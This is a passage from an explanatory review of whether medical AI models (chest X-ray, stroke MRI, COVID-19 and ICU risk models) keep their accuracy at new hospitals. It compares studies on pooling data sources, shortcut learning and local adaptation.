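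A model trained on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from Boston, therefore learns something close to the definition of each disease in CheXpert, which comes from Stanford. In Ben-David and colleagues' bound, this similarity reduces λ, the error of the best joint model, without making the images themselves more alike. So two sources on opposite sides of the country can still be close in the respect that matters for the test.

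The explanation is plausible, but three other findings complicate it.

Cohen and colleagues agree that differences in labels, more than differences in images, limit transfer between these collections, but they suspect the cause is that radiologists differ in what they see and consider worth reporting, rather than the labelling software. They point out that when the creators of MIMIC-CXR ran both NegBio and the CheXpert labeller on their reports, the two programs disagreed on at most 2.6% of cases for any finding. However, *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) explains that NegBio was set up to use the CheXpert labeller's own list of phrases for each disease, so the small disagreement is little evidence of how far the original NIH labels differ from CheXpert's.

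Second, the two collections have similar images. In 84% of X-rays in CheXpert and 58% in MIMIC-CXR, the beam passes from the front of the chest to the back, a view typically used for patients too ill to stand. The share is 40% in the NIH images, 17% in PadChest and zero in VinDr-CXR. The experiment can't separate the effect of this similarity from that of the shared labels.

Third, sharing a labeller doesn't guarantee good transfer. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, seven networks trained on MIMIC-CXR had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on CheXpert, hardly better than guessing. When trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC-CXR, they scored between 0.56 and 0.70. But these networks had much less data, because the researchers kept only images taken from back to front and then discarded many of the more common cases, which left about 14,000 images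 from CheXpert and 36,000 from MIMIC-CXR. The results also varied widely between networks, with the MIMIC-CXR models' AUROC on PadChest ranging from 0.49 to 0.86. The smaller datasets and this variation weaken the study as evidence against the shared-label explanation.

### What equal numbers leave unequal

Although each training set had 60,000 images, some contained far more disease than others. About 4.6% of the images in MIMIC-CXR show a pneumothorax, compared with 0.4% in PadChest. A sample of 60,000 images from MIMIC-CXR would therefore include about 2,760 that show a pneumothorax, while a sample of the same size from PadChest would include only about 240.

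Across all six conditions, CheXpert has 89 disease labels per 100 images, MIMIC-CXR has 77, the NIH collection has 35 and PadChest has 27. The four-source mixtures fell between the two higher and two lower rates, with 40 to 57 labels per 100 images, depending on which collection was left out.

The gains follow the same division.

| Average advantage of the four-source model over | Convolutional network | Transformer |
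|---|---|---|
| NIH and PadChest models | 0.021 | 0.025 |
| CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR models | 0.002 | 0.012 |

For the convolutional network, nearly all of the mixture's advantage is over models trained on fewer cases of disease, so adding more sick patients from the same hospital might have produced some of the same gain. The transformer results are better evidence for variety, because the model trained on the mixture also outperformed those trained on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, which contained more cases of disease than the mixture. But that advantage comes largely from the CheXpert model's low scores on VinDr-CXR and PadChest.

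The number of patients differed too. The NIH collection covers only about 31,000 people, so a sample of 60,000 images must include many repeat X-rays of the same patients. Taking 15,000 images from each of four collections gives fewer repeats, and a second X-ray of the same person usually improves a model less than an X-ray of someone new.

The training method also differed, because only the four-source models used federated training. In *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts*, Poudel, Kunwor and colleagues (2026) trained one model by the federated method and another on the same four collections gathered in one place. The federated model scored 0.047 higher on CheXpert and 0.019 to 0.038 lower on the other three. The two models had different training schedules, so the method may not fully explain these differences, but they are as large as most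 of the gains that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found from diversity.

Their significance tests don't settle the matter either. Many of the gains have p-values of 0.001, but the researchers calculated these by repeatedly resampling the test images. With up to 43,768 images in a test set, even a tiny difference between two trained models becomes statistically significant. The p-values don't show how much the scores would change if someone retrained the models from a different random start.

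Even taken at face value, the gains close only part of the gap in performance between a familiar hospital and a new one. With the convolutional network, models trained and tested on the same collection had an average AUROC of 0.836. On an unseen collection, the average was 0.778 for the single-source models (excluding the Vietnamese one) and 0.790 for the four-source models. Training on four sources instead of one thus closed about a fifth of the gap with the convolutional network, and a little over a third with the transformer. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because most of the models tested on their own collection had more than 60,000 training images. Switching from the convolutional network to the transformer raised the four-source models' average by 0.023, more than the gain from using four sources with either network.

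### Using all the images

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also trained models on the full collections. They first tested models on images from a single collection, comparing one trained only on that collection with one trained on all five. These are the results for the convolutional network.

| Tested on | Its own training images | AUROC, own images only | AUROC, all five collections |
|---|---|---|---|
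| VinDr-CXR | 15,000 | 0.887 | 0.944 |
| NIH | 86,524 | 0.774 | 0.797 |
| PadChest | 88,480 | 0.883 | 0.893 |
| CheXpert | 128,356 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 170,153 | 0.828 | 0.827 |

The smallest collection gained the most from the others, and the two largest gained nothing. MIMIC-CXR even lost 0.006 with the transformer. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues conclude that performance on X-rays from the same source as the training data depends mainly on the amount of that data, while performance on X-rays from other sources depends more on the diversity of the training data.

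Performance on some single conditions fell, which the averages don't show. Training on all five collections lowered the convolutional network's AUROC for pneumonia at CheXpert from 0.764 to 0.738, and for cardiomegaly at MIMIC-CXR from 0.809 to 0.788. At NIH, however, the AUROC for pneumonia rose from 0.688 to 0.733. A follow-up, *Boosting multi-demographic federated learning for chest radiograph analysis* (Lotfinia, Tayebiarasteh and colleagues, 2025), found the same pattern for pneumonia, with a gain at NIH and a loss at CheXpert. The two studies share a researcher and most of their data, so the follow-up is more a check on the method than an independent replication.

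The size of a collection doesn't alone determine how much federated training improves results on its own patients. Lotfinia and colleagues added X-rays of Vietnamese children, whose median age was two. With 7,728 training images, this collection was the smallest in their study, so on size alone it should have gained the most. But federated training with four adult collections raised its AUROC only from 0.767 to 0.774, which could easily be chance, while VinDr-CXR, with about twice as many images, went from 0.912 to 0.937. A small hospital benefits from other hospitals' data only if their patients are similar enough to its own.

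Starting from weights learned from non-medical photographs raised the children's score to 0.786 and recovered more than half of CheXpert's loss. However, Lotfinia and colleagues compared these models with local ones that lacked the new starting weights, so the improvement may come from those weights and not from sharing.

Poudel and colleagues found that the largest of their four collections gained a lot from federated training. They adapted BiomedCLIP, a model pretrained on 15 million captioned biomedical figures, to the NIH, CheXpert, VinDr-CXR and PadChest images. Federated training raised the AUROC on CheXpert, the largest collection, from 0.636 to 0.732, but lowered it on PadChest from 0.887 to 0.859. The model trained on CheXpert alone did worse on CheXpert's test images than the NIH model did. One plausible reason is that Poudel and colleagues counted uncertain findings as positive,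 whereas Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues counted them as negative. If many of the resulting labels were wrong, CheXpert's 153,182 images would not have helped much. Poudel and colleagues trained each model only once, but changes of this size are unlikely to be only noise.

They also tried merging the four separately trained models in a single step. Giving each collection equal weight gave an average AUROC of 0.781. Weighting the collections by number of images, which let CheXpert dominate, reduced it to 0.743.

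### Adding to a source or replacing it

When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested models trained on the full datasets, the four-source model beat every single-source model on all five unseen collections, with both types of network. This included CheXpert, where the MIMIC-CXR model had done best when the training sets were equal in size.

The difference between the two mixtures helps explain the reversal. Mixing sources in the equal-size test replaced 45,000 images from MIMIC-CXR, the most useful collection, with less useful ones, leaving only 15,000. The full-size mixture kept all 170,153 MIMIC-CXR images and added 190,004 from the other three collections. A hospital network that already has a good source can usually do the same, adding outside data without discarding its own.

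But the full-size runs change quantity and diversity together. For each test, the four-source model had between 2.1 and 2.8 times as many images as the largest single source. Another 190,000 X-rays from Boston might have helped on CheXpert too. *HarMoE* (2026) expanded its pretraining data from 377,000 to 873,000 X-rays by adding collections, and used a network design that separates signs of disease from the peculiarities of each collection. It reports better transfer to new data, but the quantity, sources and design all changed at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to diversity alone.

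### Which kind of variety

Counting sources is also a crude way to measure diversity. In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect pneumothorax on five versions of PadChest: all patients, only women, only men, and only the images from each of its two scanners. They also measured how varied each version was in several ways. Most measures of variety in the images or in patient data such as age and sex had little relation to the models' AUROC.

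The Fréchet inception distance was the exception among the image measures. It compares a training set with a separate reference set, so it measures resemblance to particular images rather than variety itself. This fits the MIMIC-CXR result on CheXpert, although a ranking of five training sets of different sizes is weak evidence.

Sourget and colleagues interviewed a radiology resident, who named the scanner as the main source of diversity in practice. Training on images from only one scanner did lower AUROC considerably. But models trained on images from both scanners began to use the scanner as a shortcut to the diagnosis, much as Zech's pooled network could use the hospital.

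## A stroke MRI model that failed elsewhere and a COVID-19 X-ray model that did not

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found modest gains from mixing data sources. The gains look much larger in a study of stroke patients in South Korea. But a COVID-19 model trained in Detroit performed almost as well when researchers tested it in Wisconsin and Spain, even though all of its COVID-19 training cases came from one health system.

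When a stroke cuts off blood to part of the brain, the damaged tissue shows up as a bright area on diffusion-weighted MRI, a scan sensitive to the movement of water. The size of that area helps doctors choose a treatment, but outlining it by hand is slow. The Korean researchers trained networks to draw the outlines and compared the results with reference outlines made under a specialist's guidance. They measured the match with the *Dice score*, which is twice the overlap between two outlined areas divided by the sum of their sizes. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. If the reference outline contains 100 pixels, the network's contains 80, and they share 60, the score is 120/180, or 0.67.

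They trained one network on 382 scans from a single university hospital.

| Tested on | Scans | Dice score |
|---|---|---|
| The same hospital | 94 | 0.70 |
| Another university hospital | 2,777 | 0.50 |
| Three further hospitals | 50 | 0.51 |
| A public competition dataset (ISLES 2022) | 250 | 0.33 |

They also trained networks on scans from ten hospitals, including that one, and varied the number of scans.

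| Scans from ten hospitals | Dice score at those hospitals |
|---|---|
| 217 | 0.58 |
| 433 | 0.61 |
| 866 | 0.65 |
| 1,732 | 0.67 |
| 4,330 | 0.68 |
| 8,661 | 0.70 |

The network trained on 433 scans is the closest match in training data size to the single-hospital network, which had 51 fewer scans. At the other university hospital, the 433-scan network scored above 0.61, while the single-hospital network scored 0.50. The extra 51 scans can't explain this gap, because the network trained on 217 scans, little more than half as many as the single-hospital network had, still scored 0.56 there.

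Variety in general may not explain the result. About 97% of the scans at the other university hospital came from GE machines, which also produced 20% of the scans in the ten-hospital training data. A proportional sample of 217 would contain about 44 GE scans, and these may have helped more than the rest of the mixture. The researchers also trained only one single-hospital network, and scans from a different hospital might have produced a better or worse one.

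### Larger strokes at the new hospital

The patients at the other university hospital had larger areas of damage, with a median of 4.2 mL compared with 1.9 mL in the ten-hospital test set. Large areas are easier to score well on. If a network draws its outline one pixel too wide on every side, the Dice score is 0.62 for a square of 4 by 4 pixels and 0.90 for a square of 20 by 20 pixels. In the Korean study, scores reached about 0.8 for large areas and about 0.6 for small ones.

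This probably explains why the ten-hospital networks trained on 433 or more scans did better at the new hospital than at their own. The single-hospital network's fall from 0.70 to 0.50 probably understates how much performance it lost, because it was also tested on the easier patients.

More scans from the ten hospitals raised the score at the new one from 0.56 with 217 scans to 0.73 with 8,661. The researchers had no comparably large set from a single hospital, so they couldn't test whether more scans from just one would have had the same effect.

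Alis, Yergin and colleagues (2021), in *Inter-vendor performance of deep learning in segmenting acute ischemic lesions*, come closer to such a test. They trained one network on 2,385 stroke scans from three hospitals with Siemens machines and another on 3,157 scans from three hospitals with GE machines. These sets were six to eight times as large as the Korean single-hospital set. On new scans from the same manufacturer, both networks had a median Dice score of 0.86. Even with thousands of training scans from three hospitals, the Siemens network's score fell to 0.73 and the GE network's to 0.76 on scans from the other manufacturer.

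A radiologist who independently outlined both test sets scored 0.87 on each. This suggests that one way of drawing outlines could suit both groups of hospitals, and that the model's drop in performance came mostly from differences in the images, although different outlining habits could have contributed. In Ben-David and colleagues' terms, λ was probably small.

### The COVID-19 model from Detroit

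Zhang, Tie and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task*, trained a model to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays, using 17,537 X-rays from 8,066 patients at Henry Ford Health, a group of five hospitals in Detroit. They tested it with the same cut-off everywhere. Sensitivity is the share of COVID-19 patients the model flagged.

| Tested on | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
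|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Ford, the following month | 0.82 | 51% | 94% |
| University of Wisconsin hospitals | 0.82 | 50% | 95% |
| Eleven hospitals in the Valencia region, Spain | 0.81 | 52% | 91% |
| MIDRC, a multi-institution collection | 0.79 | 45% | 92% |

The equipment was very different. Carestream made the machines behind 53% of the training images, while 85% of the Wisconsin images came from Philips machines. Yet the model's performance barely changed, even at a fixed cut-off. (It was never very good, since it missed about half of the COVID-19 patients at every site.)

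Zhang and colleagues also repeated the training with smaller samples of the Detroit patients. The table shows the AUROC at each site.

| Training patients | Henry Ford | Wisconsin | Spain | MIDRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.732 | 0.729 | 0.725 | 0.700 |
| 800 | 0.794 | 0.785 | 0.781 | 0.757 |
| 2,000 | 0.808 | 0.800 | 0.796 | 0.771 |
| 6,000 | 0.818 | 0.813 | 0.809 | 0.786 |

Adding training patients from Detroit improved the model just as much elsewhere as in Detroit. Going from 100 to 6,000 patients raised the AUROC by 0.084 to 0.086 on all four test sets, but it did not narrow the gap between them. The AUROC was 0.032 higher on Henry Ford than on MIDRC with 100 training patients, and still 0.032 higher with 6,000. This is what one would expect if the extra data reduced the sampling error but not the mismatch, which happened to be small.

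Most of the improvement came from the first 800 patients, who accounted for 0.062 of the 0.086 gain at Henry Ford. Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve of the form *aNᵏ + b*, where *N* is the number of patients, and found *k* between −0.21 and −0.25. With *k* in that range, ten times as many patients close about 40% of the gap between the AUROC and its ceiling. The curve, fitted to samples of up to 2,000 patients, predicted an AUROC of 0.819 at Henry Ford with 6,000 patients, almost exactly what they measured.

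However, the COVID-19 model's training was broader than "trained on a single source" suggests. Before it was trained on X-rays from the five Detroit hospitals, it was trained on the NIH X-rays that Zech and colleagues used, which are labeled for 14 common conditions. That may be why 100 COVID-19 training patients were enough for an AUROC above 0.7. The Korean researchers report no comparable pretraining on another hospital's scans for the stroke networks.

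### A perfect score at home

Zhang and colleagues attribute the model's good performance elsewhere partly to how they selected the data. Some earlier projects took their COVID-19 X-rays from one place and their healthy ones from another, or from before the pandemic, so a model could separate the two groups by where or when the X-rays were taken rather than by signs of disease. In Detroit, the patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals in the same months, and all had a PCR test within seven days of the X-ray.

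*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gives better evidence that this matters. It compared a model trained on 25,317 Henry Ford X-rays with one trained on 29,986 X-rays from COVIDx, a public dataset.

| Trained on | Own test set | Wisconsin | Spain | MIDRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
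| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The COVIDx model had more training images and a perfect score on its own test set, but did little better than guessing elsewhere. To find out why, the researchers took healthy X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, altered the sharpness of half of them, and trained a network to tell the two halves apart. Although its training included no COVID-19 cases, this network separated the COVIDx patients with COVID-19 from those without, with an AUROC of 0.84. A model could therefore do well on COVIDx by detecting how sharp the image was. A similar network for contrast reached 0.81. On the Wisconsin, Spanish and MIDRC images, both networks scored between 0.45 and 0.56, close to chance.

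The follow-up also reduces a doubt about the original study. In 2022, the researchers had used another network to remove X-rays without visible signs of lung disease from both the training and test sets, which could have made the patients at different hospitals artificially similar. The 2023 paper doesn't describe such a filter, and its Wisconsin and Spanish test sets are over 40% larger, so the researchers presumably kept those patients. The AUROC was a little lower at every site, but the gaps between sites remained small.

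Careful selection of patients is a less convincing explanation for the stroke network's failure. The network had to identify which parts of each brain were damaged, and almost every scan contains both damaged and healthy tissue. A mark identifying the hospital or the machine does not show where the damage is. It seems more likely that the damage itself looked different on other machines.

### Whether MRI transfers worse than X-ray

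Many MRI scanner settings, including the timing of the radio pulses, change how bright one tissue looks relative to another. CT scanners are more standardised. In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this affects how well models transfer between scanners. They divided seven public datasets by scanner manufacturer, trained models on one group of images, and tested them on both. On average, changing the manufacturer lowered AUROC by 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-ray and 0.02 for CT.

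This ordering would fit the contrast between the stroke and COVID-19 models, but it depends heavily on a single dataset. The next table shows the results for each dataset averaged over both directions of transfer, except for kidney CT, where only one direction was reported.

| Dataset | Average change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Prostate MRI | −0.16 |
| Chest X-ray | −0.07 |
| Kidney CT | −0.06 |
| Lung CT | −0.04 |
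| Breast MRI | −0.03 |
| Head and neck CT | −0.02 |
| Throat CT | +0.01 |

Breast MRI lost less performance than chest X-ray, and without the prostate dataset the MRI results would look no worse than the weaker CT results. The prostate scans also came from three Dutch centres, so the patients may have differed along with the scanner manufacturer. The paper is also inconsistent about these scans. In its table, models trained on Siemens images fail on other machines, with an AUROC of 0.505, but its appendix describes the Siemens models as the ones that transferred well.

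The task may matter as much as the type of image. Guo and colleagues' models all classified images or parts of images. The researchers suggest that outlining could be more vulnerable because it is often harder and requires a decision about every pixel, which gives a network more opportunity to overfit. Unlike AUROC, the Dice score also depends on the cut-off. If a new machine raised the score of every pixel in a brain scan, the outline would grow and the Dice score could fall. But the cut-off can't fully explain the difference between the two models, because the COVID-19 model also kept nearly the same sensitivity and specificity at a fixed cut-off.

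The type of task does not determine whether a model will work at a new centre, either. In *Data-centric strategies enable cross-center generalization of convolutional neural networks*, a network that outlines the whole brain on CT scans had a Dice score of 0.963 at a new centre before any adaptation. The brain is large and easy to find, unlike a small stroke. Classification can also fail badly. *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading* describes a model that detected diabetic eye disease on retinal photographs with an AUROC of 0.984 on its own dataset and 0.795 on another. Its sensitivity fell from 93% to 35%. Recalibrating the model with local labels recovered only part of the loss in severity grading.

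### Fifty scans from the new hospital

A hospital that can't predict whether a model will transfer can try *local adaptation*: training the model further, or recalibrating it, on a small amount of the hospital's own data. The Korean researchers took the network trained on 217 scans from ten hospitals and trained it further on 50 scans from the new university hospital. Its Dice score there rose from 0.56 to 0.67, about what the network trained on 866 scans scored without local data. Adding 50 local scans therefore raised the score about as much as adding 649 scans from the original hospitals. With 200 local scans, the score reached 0.71.

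Networks trained on more data gained less from local scans. The one trained on 8,661 scans went from 0.73 to 0.74 with 50 local scans, which could be chance, and to 0.76 with 1,000. Some of this gain may have come from marking more tissue. After training on 50 local scans, the network marked 73% of the damaged tissue, up from 69%, but the share of marked tissue that was damaged fell from 86% to 82%.

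Adaptation also made the networks worse at the original ten hospitals. After adaptation on 200 local scans, the Dice score at those hospitals fell by 0.10 for the network first trained on 866 scans and by 0.03 for the one first trained on 8,661. This is a problem only if all the hospitals must share one network, since otherwise the new hospital can use its own adapted copy.

The researchers adapted only the ten-hospital networks, so their study can't show whether local scans would have fixed the single-hospital one. Alis and colleagues' results suggest they might have. Further training on 397 GE scans raised the Siemens-trained network's score on GE images from 0.73 to 0.83, and further training on 301 Siemens scans raised the GE-trained network's score on Siemens images from 0.76 to 0.85. Each added set was about an eighth the size of a full training set, but it closed at least 80% of the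 gap with a network trained on that manufacturer's scans from the start.

For easier tasks, even fewer examples can be enough. Five local scans raised the CT brain network's Dice score from 0.963 to 0.978 and eliminated its worst failures. Going from 15 scans to 75 added very little. Artificially varying the training images seems to be a poor substitute for adding real local ones. When Guo and colleagues added random noise to their training images, the models did worse on both groups of scanners.

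Local data can also make a model worse when there is too little of it or its labels are poor. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) tested a model for measuring the heads of unborn babies on images from a low-cost handheld ultrasound probe. The model's error against the hospital's records was 17.1 mm, and further training on two local images increased it significantly. Larger local sets gave better and more consistent results, but none significantly improved on the unmodified model. The hand-drawn outlines used for the training differed from the hospital's records by 10.4 mm, so a model that reproduced them perfectly would still have had more than half of the original error.

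## Intensive care predictions across hospitals and countries

The stroke and COVID-19 models used scans, which vary with the machine. Intensive care unit (ICU) records also vary with what staff choose to measure and which patients they admit. In *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning Prediction*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2024) tested how well models trained on these records transfer between four public databases. The databases hold 334,812 ICU stays, of which 311,400 met the study's criteria.

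| | Amsterdam (AUMCdb) | Swiss (HiRID) | eICU | Boston (MIMIC-IV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 1 | 1 | 208, across the US | 1 |
| ICU stays | 20,636 | 32,338 | 182,774 | 75,652 |
| Died in the ICU | 15.8% | 8.2% | 5.5% | 7.3% |
| Kidney injury | 18.6% | 23.2% | 37.9% | 41.7% |
| Sepsis | 4.2% | 6.6% | 4.7% | 5.6% |

After a patient's first 24 hours, the networks estimated the risk of death in the ICU. Every hour, they also estimated the risk that kidney injury or sepsis (organ failure caused by an infection) would begin within the next six hours. Their inputs were 52 features, mostly vital signs and blood tests, along with markers for missing values. The markers indicated which tests the staff had ordered, so a network could learn local habits like the lactate testing in the city hospital example.

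The researchers trained one model on each database. They also trained a pooled model on each set of three and tested it on the fourth. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, their 2023 preprint, lists the AUROC for every pairing of training and test data. These are the results for one of the three types of network they tried.

| Prediction | Tested on | Local model | Best outside source | Worst outside source | Other three pooled |
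|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Amsterdam | 0.839 | 0.825 (eICU) | 0.753 (Swiss) | 0.827 |
| Death | Swiss | 0.859 | 0.808 (Boston) | 0.746 (Amsterdam) | 0.785 |
| Death | eICU | 0.856 | 0.821 (Boston) | 0.730 (Swiss) | 0.828 |
| Death | Boston | 0.869 | 0.848 (eICU) | 0.756 (Swiss) | 0.839 |
| Kidney injury | Amsterdam | 0.885 | 0.884 (Boston) | 0.704 (Swiss) | 0.856 |
| Kidney injury | Swiss | 0.826 | 0.709 (Boston) | 0.645 (Amsterdam) | 0.683 |
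| Kidney injury | eICU | 0.875 | 0.842 (Boston) | 0.640 (Swiss) | 0.804 |
| Kidney injury | Boston | 0.876 | 0.848 (eICU) | 0.641 (Swiss) | 0.835 |
| Sepsis | Amsterdam | 0.753 | 0.723 (Swiss) | 0.697 (eICU) | 0.742 |
| Sepsis | Swiss | 0.785 | 0.722 (Boston) | 0.672 (Amsterdam) | 0.746 |
| Sepsis | eICU | 0.741 | 0.697 (Boston) | 0.597 (Swiss) | 0.711 |
| Sepsis | Boston | 0.816 | 0.764 (eICU) | 0.657 (Swiss) | 0.787 |

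The Amsterdam model of kidney injury had the largest drop, 0.240, from 0.885 on Amsterdam patients to 0.645 on the Swiss patients. It dropped by 0.210 on eICU.

Rockenschaub and colleagues conclude that the pooled models did roughly as well as the best single-source model. This is true on average, with the pooled models only 0.004 behind over the 12 tests, but the results differed across the three predictions. For sepsis, the pooled models beat the best single-source model in every test, by 0.014 to 0.024. For kidney injury, they did worse in every test, by 0.013 to 0.038. They beat a model from a randomly picked outside source by about 0.05 on average. As with the chest X-rays, pooling mainly protected against picking a poor source.

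The pooled models also often overestimated risk. The researchers had recalibrated them, but only on patients from the training databases. As at the rural hospital, differences in how common the outcomes are could explain at least some of the overestimation. For example, the death rate in the Amsterdam data is almost three times that in eICU.

### At least one similar hospital

Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that pooling helps because each added hospital raises the chance that at least one of them resembles the target. If each hospital independently has a 5% chance of being similar enough, the chance that at least one of three training hospitals is similar enough is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. With 20 hospitals it is 64%, and with 208 it is almost 100%. This could explain why Spathis and Hyland had trouble finding parts of eICU where models transfer badly when they looked in 2022.

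But hospitals in one country are not independent samples. All of eICU's hospitals belong to the same US telehealth programme, and they may not include one that works like the Swiss hospital. At the Swiss hospital, the kidney injury model trained on eICU data scored 0.707, compared with 0.826 for the local model.

A similar hospital may also not help much if the other hospitals outweigh it in training. The kidney injury results contradict the preprint's suggestion that a pooled model should do at least as well as one trained only on its most suitable source. One reason may be that the training procedure gave each database equal weight, regardless of size. In the test on eICU, the Amsterdam and Swiss databases therefore had two thirds of the weight, although models trained on them alone scored only 0.675 and 0.640, compared with 0.842 for the Boston model. If every stay had counted equally,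 Boston would have had 56% of the weight instead of a third.

The Boston model of kidney injury did as well in Amsterdam as the local model (0.884 against 0.885), but the Amsterdam model did much worse in Boston than the local one (0.766 against 0.876). Similarity alone doesn't explain these results either, because it should work in both directions. A better explanation may be that Boston's database covers the kinds of patients Amsterdam treats, but not the reverse. Most of Amsterdam's admissions are surgical and most of Boston's are medical, but Boston's database is so much larger that it also has more surgical stays (25,674 against 14,007). Amsterdam's has only 4,131 medical stays, against Boston's 49,217.

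If so, the size of a source matters too, because a large database is more likely to include enough patients like those at the target. In 11 of the 12 tests, the best outside source was one of the two American databases, which are also the two largest. Rockenschaub and colleagues didn't compare databases of equal size, so their results can't separate the effect of size from that of similarity.

They also trained a model on all four databases at once. For kidney injury, it scored 0.815 on the Swiss patients and between 0.863 and 0.899 on the others, close to or above the local models. This suggests that a single model can serve all four populations, so λ, the error of the best joint model, is probably small. The Swiss patients were hard to predict from outside because the other databases gave the model too little information about them. (The joint model may also have recognised the Swiss records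 and applied a separate rule to them, much as pooled X-ray models can use the hospital as a shortcut.)

### A steady score that hides a loss

A model's score can stay the same at a new hospital even though the model is poorly suited to it. Rockenschaub and colleagues give an example from sepsis, with figures slightly different from those in the table. A model trained on eICU had an AUROC of 0.749 on eICU patients and 0.769 in Boston, where a model trained on Boston patients scored 0.824. The eICU model seemed to transfer perfectly because Boston's patients were easier to rank, but it scored 0.055 lower there than the local model.

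A large drop can also overstate the loss from transfer. In the table, the Boston sepsis model falls from 0.816 in Boston to 0.697 on eICU, a drop of 0.119. But the local eICU model reaches only 0.741, so transfer accounts for 0.044 of the drop. The remaining 0.075 reflects eICU patients being harder to rank.

Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend reporting the score of a locally trained model whenever the external data set is large enough. Without that score for comparison, a hospital can't tell whether a purchased model does badly because the model is poor or because the hospital's patients are hard to predict. This matters when hospitals reach opposite conclusions about the same commercial sepsis alarm.

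However, a model trained on several databases can score higher than the local model, because a small hospital may have too few patients to train a good one. For sepsis in Amsterdam, the local model scored 0.753 and the model trained on all four databases scored 0.808. Amsterdam had only 764 sepsis cases, so its local model probably had a large sampling error.

### Training methods designed for new hospitals

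Rockenschaub and colleagues also tried five training methods that are meant to make a model rely on patterns common to all of its sources:

- CORAL penalises a network if its internal representations of patients differ between databases.
- VREx penalises it if its error is larger on some databases than on others.
- Fishr penalises differences in the gradients, the signals that tell the network how to change during training.
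- MLDG repeatedly treats some of the training databases as if they were new hospitals, and favours changes that also help there.
- GroupDRO gives more weight to whichever database the model currently handles worst.

None of the methods consistently beat ordinary pooled training. VREx produced the largest gain, raising the AUROC for kidney injury on the Swiss patients from 0.683 to 0.754. But on the same prediction it lowered the AUROC in Amsterdam from 0.856 to 0.802, in Boston from 0.835 to 0.746, and on eICU from 0.804 to 0.656. A hospital without test data of its own would not know which result to expect. GroupDRO was the only method that never did significantly worse than ordinary training, and it did significantly better in two of 12 tests. The threshold for significance was a lenient 0.1, so with 60 comparisons a few differences would appear significant by chance.

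Three training databases may be too few to show which patterns are stable. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, had more success with nine databases covering 400,000 patients. They trained on five or six of them at a time. Their method adds a penalty to the usual squared error on each database:

loss = average squared error + (γ − 1) × (average error)²

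The average error in a database is zero if the model's overestimates and underestimates there cancel out. A model that predicts too high in one database and too low in another therefore receives an extra penalty, even if it is right on average over both. With γ = 1, there is no extra penalty.

The idea is that causal relations should hold everywhere, while other correlations depend on how doctors work. For example, drugs that raise blood pressure do so at any hospital. But patients who receive them are more likely to die, because doctors give them to the sickest patients, and the strength of that correlation depends on the hospital's policy.

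For predictions of creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, the best values of γ reduced the squared error by about 1–3% on several databases. For some databases, a hospital would have needed about twice as many patients of its own to match the improved model. Not every database showed a gain, and choosing γ without data from the target was difficult. The usual procedure, which leaves out each training database in turn, tended to give values that were too low for the most unusual hospitals.

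### Equal samples from ten American hospitals

Rockenschaub and colleagues treated eICU as one source, but in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) compared hospitals within eICU. They took the ten hospitals with the most stays, drew 1,631 stays at random from each, and trained simple models (logistic regressions on 14 features) to predict death in hospital. They repeated this 100 times with new samples.

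Across all pairs of hospitals, the median change in AUROC from the training hospital to the test hospital was −0.018. The middle half of the changes ranged from −0.065 to +0.032, so in many pairs the model did better at the test hospital. The model trained at the largest hospital (hospital 73 in the database) had a median AUROC loss of 0.087.

The largest hospital, hospital 73, may have been such a poor source because the equal samples removed its advantage in size and because unusually few of its patients die. Shen and colleagues, who used the same database, give its death rate as 1.9%, compared with 5–10% at other hospitals. At those rates, 1,631 stays would include about 31 deaths at hospital 73 and 80 to 160 elsewhere, so its sample contained less information than a sample of the same size from another hospital. Shen and colleagues also found that a model trained on another hospital's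 patients could score 0.06 higher at hospital 73 than one trained on hospital 73's own patients.

Singh and colleagues then pooled hospitals into four US regions and tested models from one region on another.

| | Between hospitals | Between regions |
|---|---|---|
| Stays drawn from each | 1,631 | 5,000 |
| Median AUROC on the new population | 0.801 | 0.804 |
| Median change in AUROC | −0.018 | −0.001 |
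| Median calibration slope | 0.853 | 0.968 |
| Median racial difference in missed deaths | 0.093 | 0.040 |

Pooling almost eliminated the average gap, but this is weak evidence for the value of variety. The regional models had three times as much data, which alone would reduce overfitting. The calibration slope fits that explanation. A slope below 1 means a model's high predicted risks are too high and its low ones too low, which is typical of a model trained on too few patients.

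The median AUROC on the new population also hardly rose. The gap shrank largely because the regional models' scores in their own regions were closer to their scores elsewhere. A hospital deciding whether to use a model needs to know how well it works on that hospital's patients, but the test sets were regions too. If a model failed badly at one hospital and did well at the others, its regional score would barely drop.

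The last row compares how often the models missed deaths among Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, taken together, and among all other patients. Singh and colleagues conclude that pooling did not remove the racial differences. The models sometimes missed deaths more often in the first group and sometimes in the second, and neither AUROC nor calibration showed where these differences would occur.

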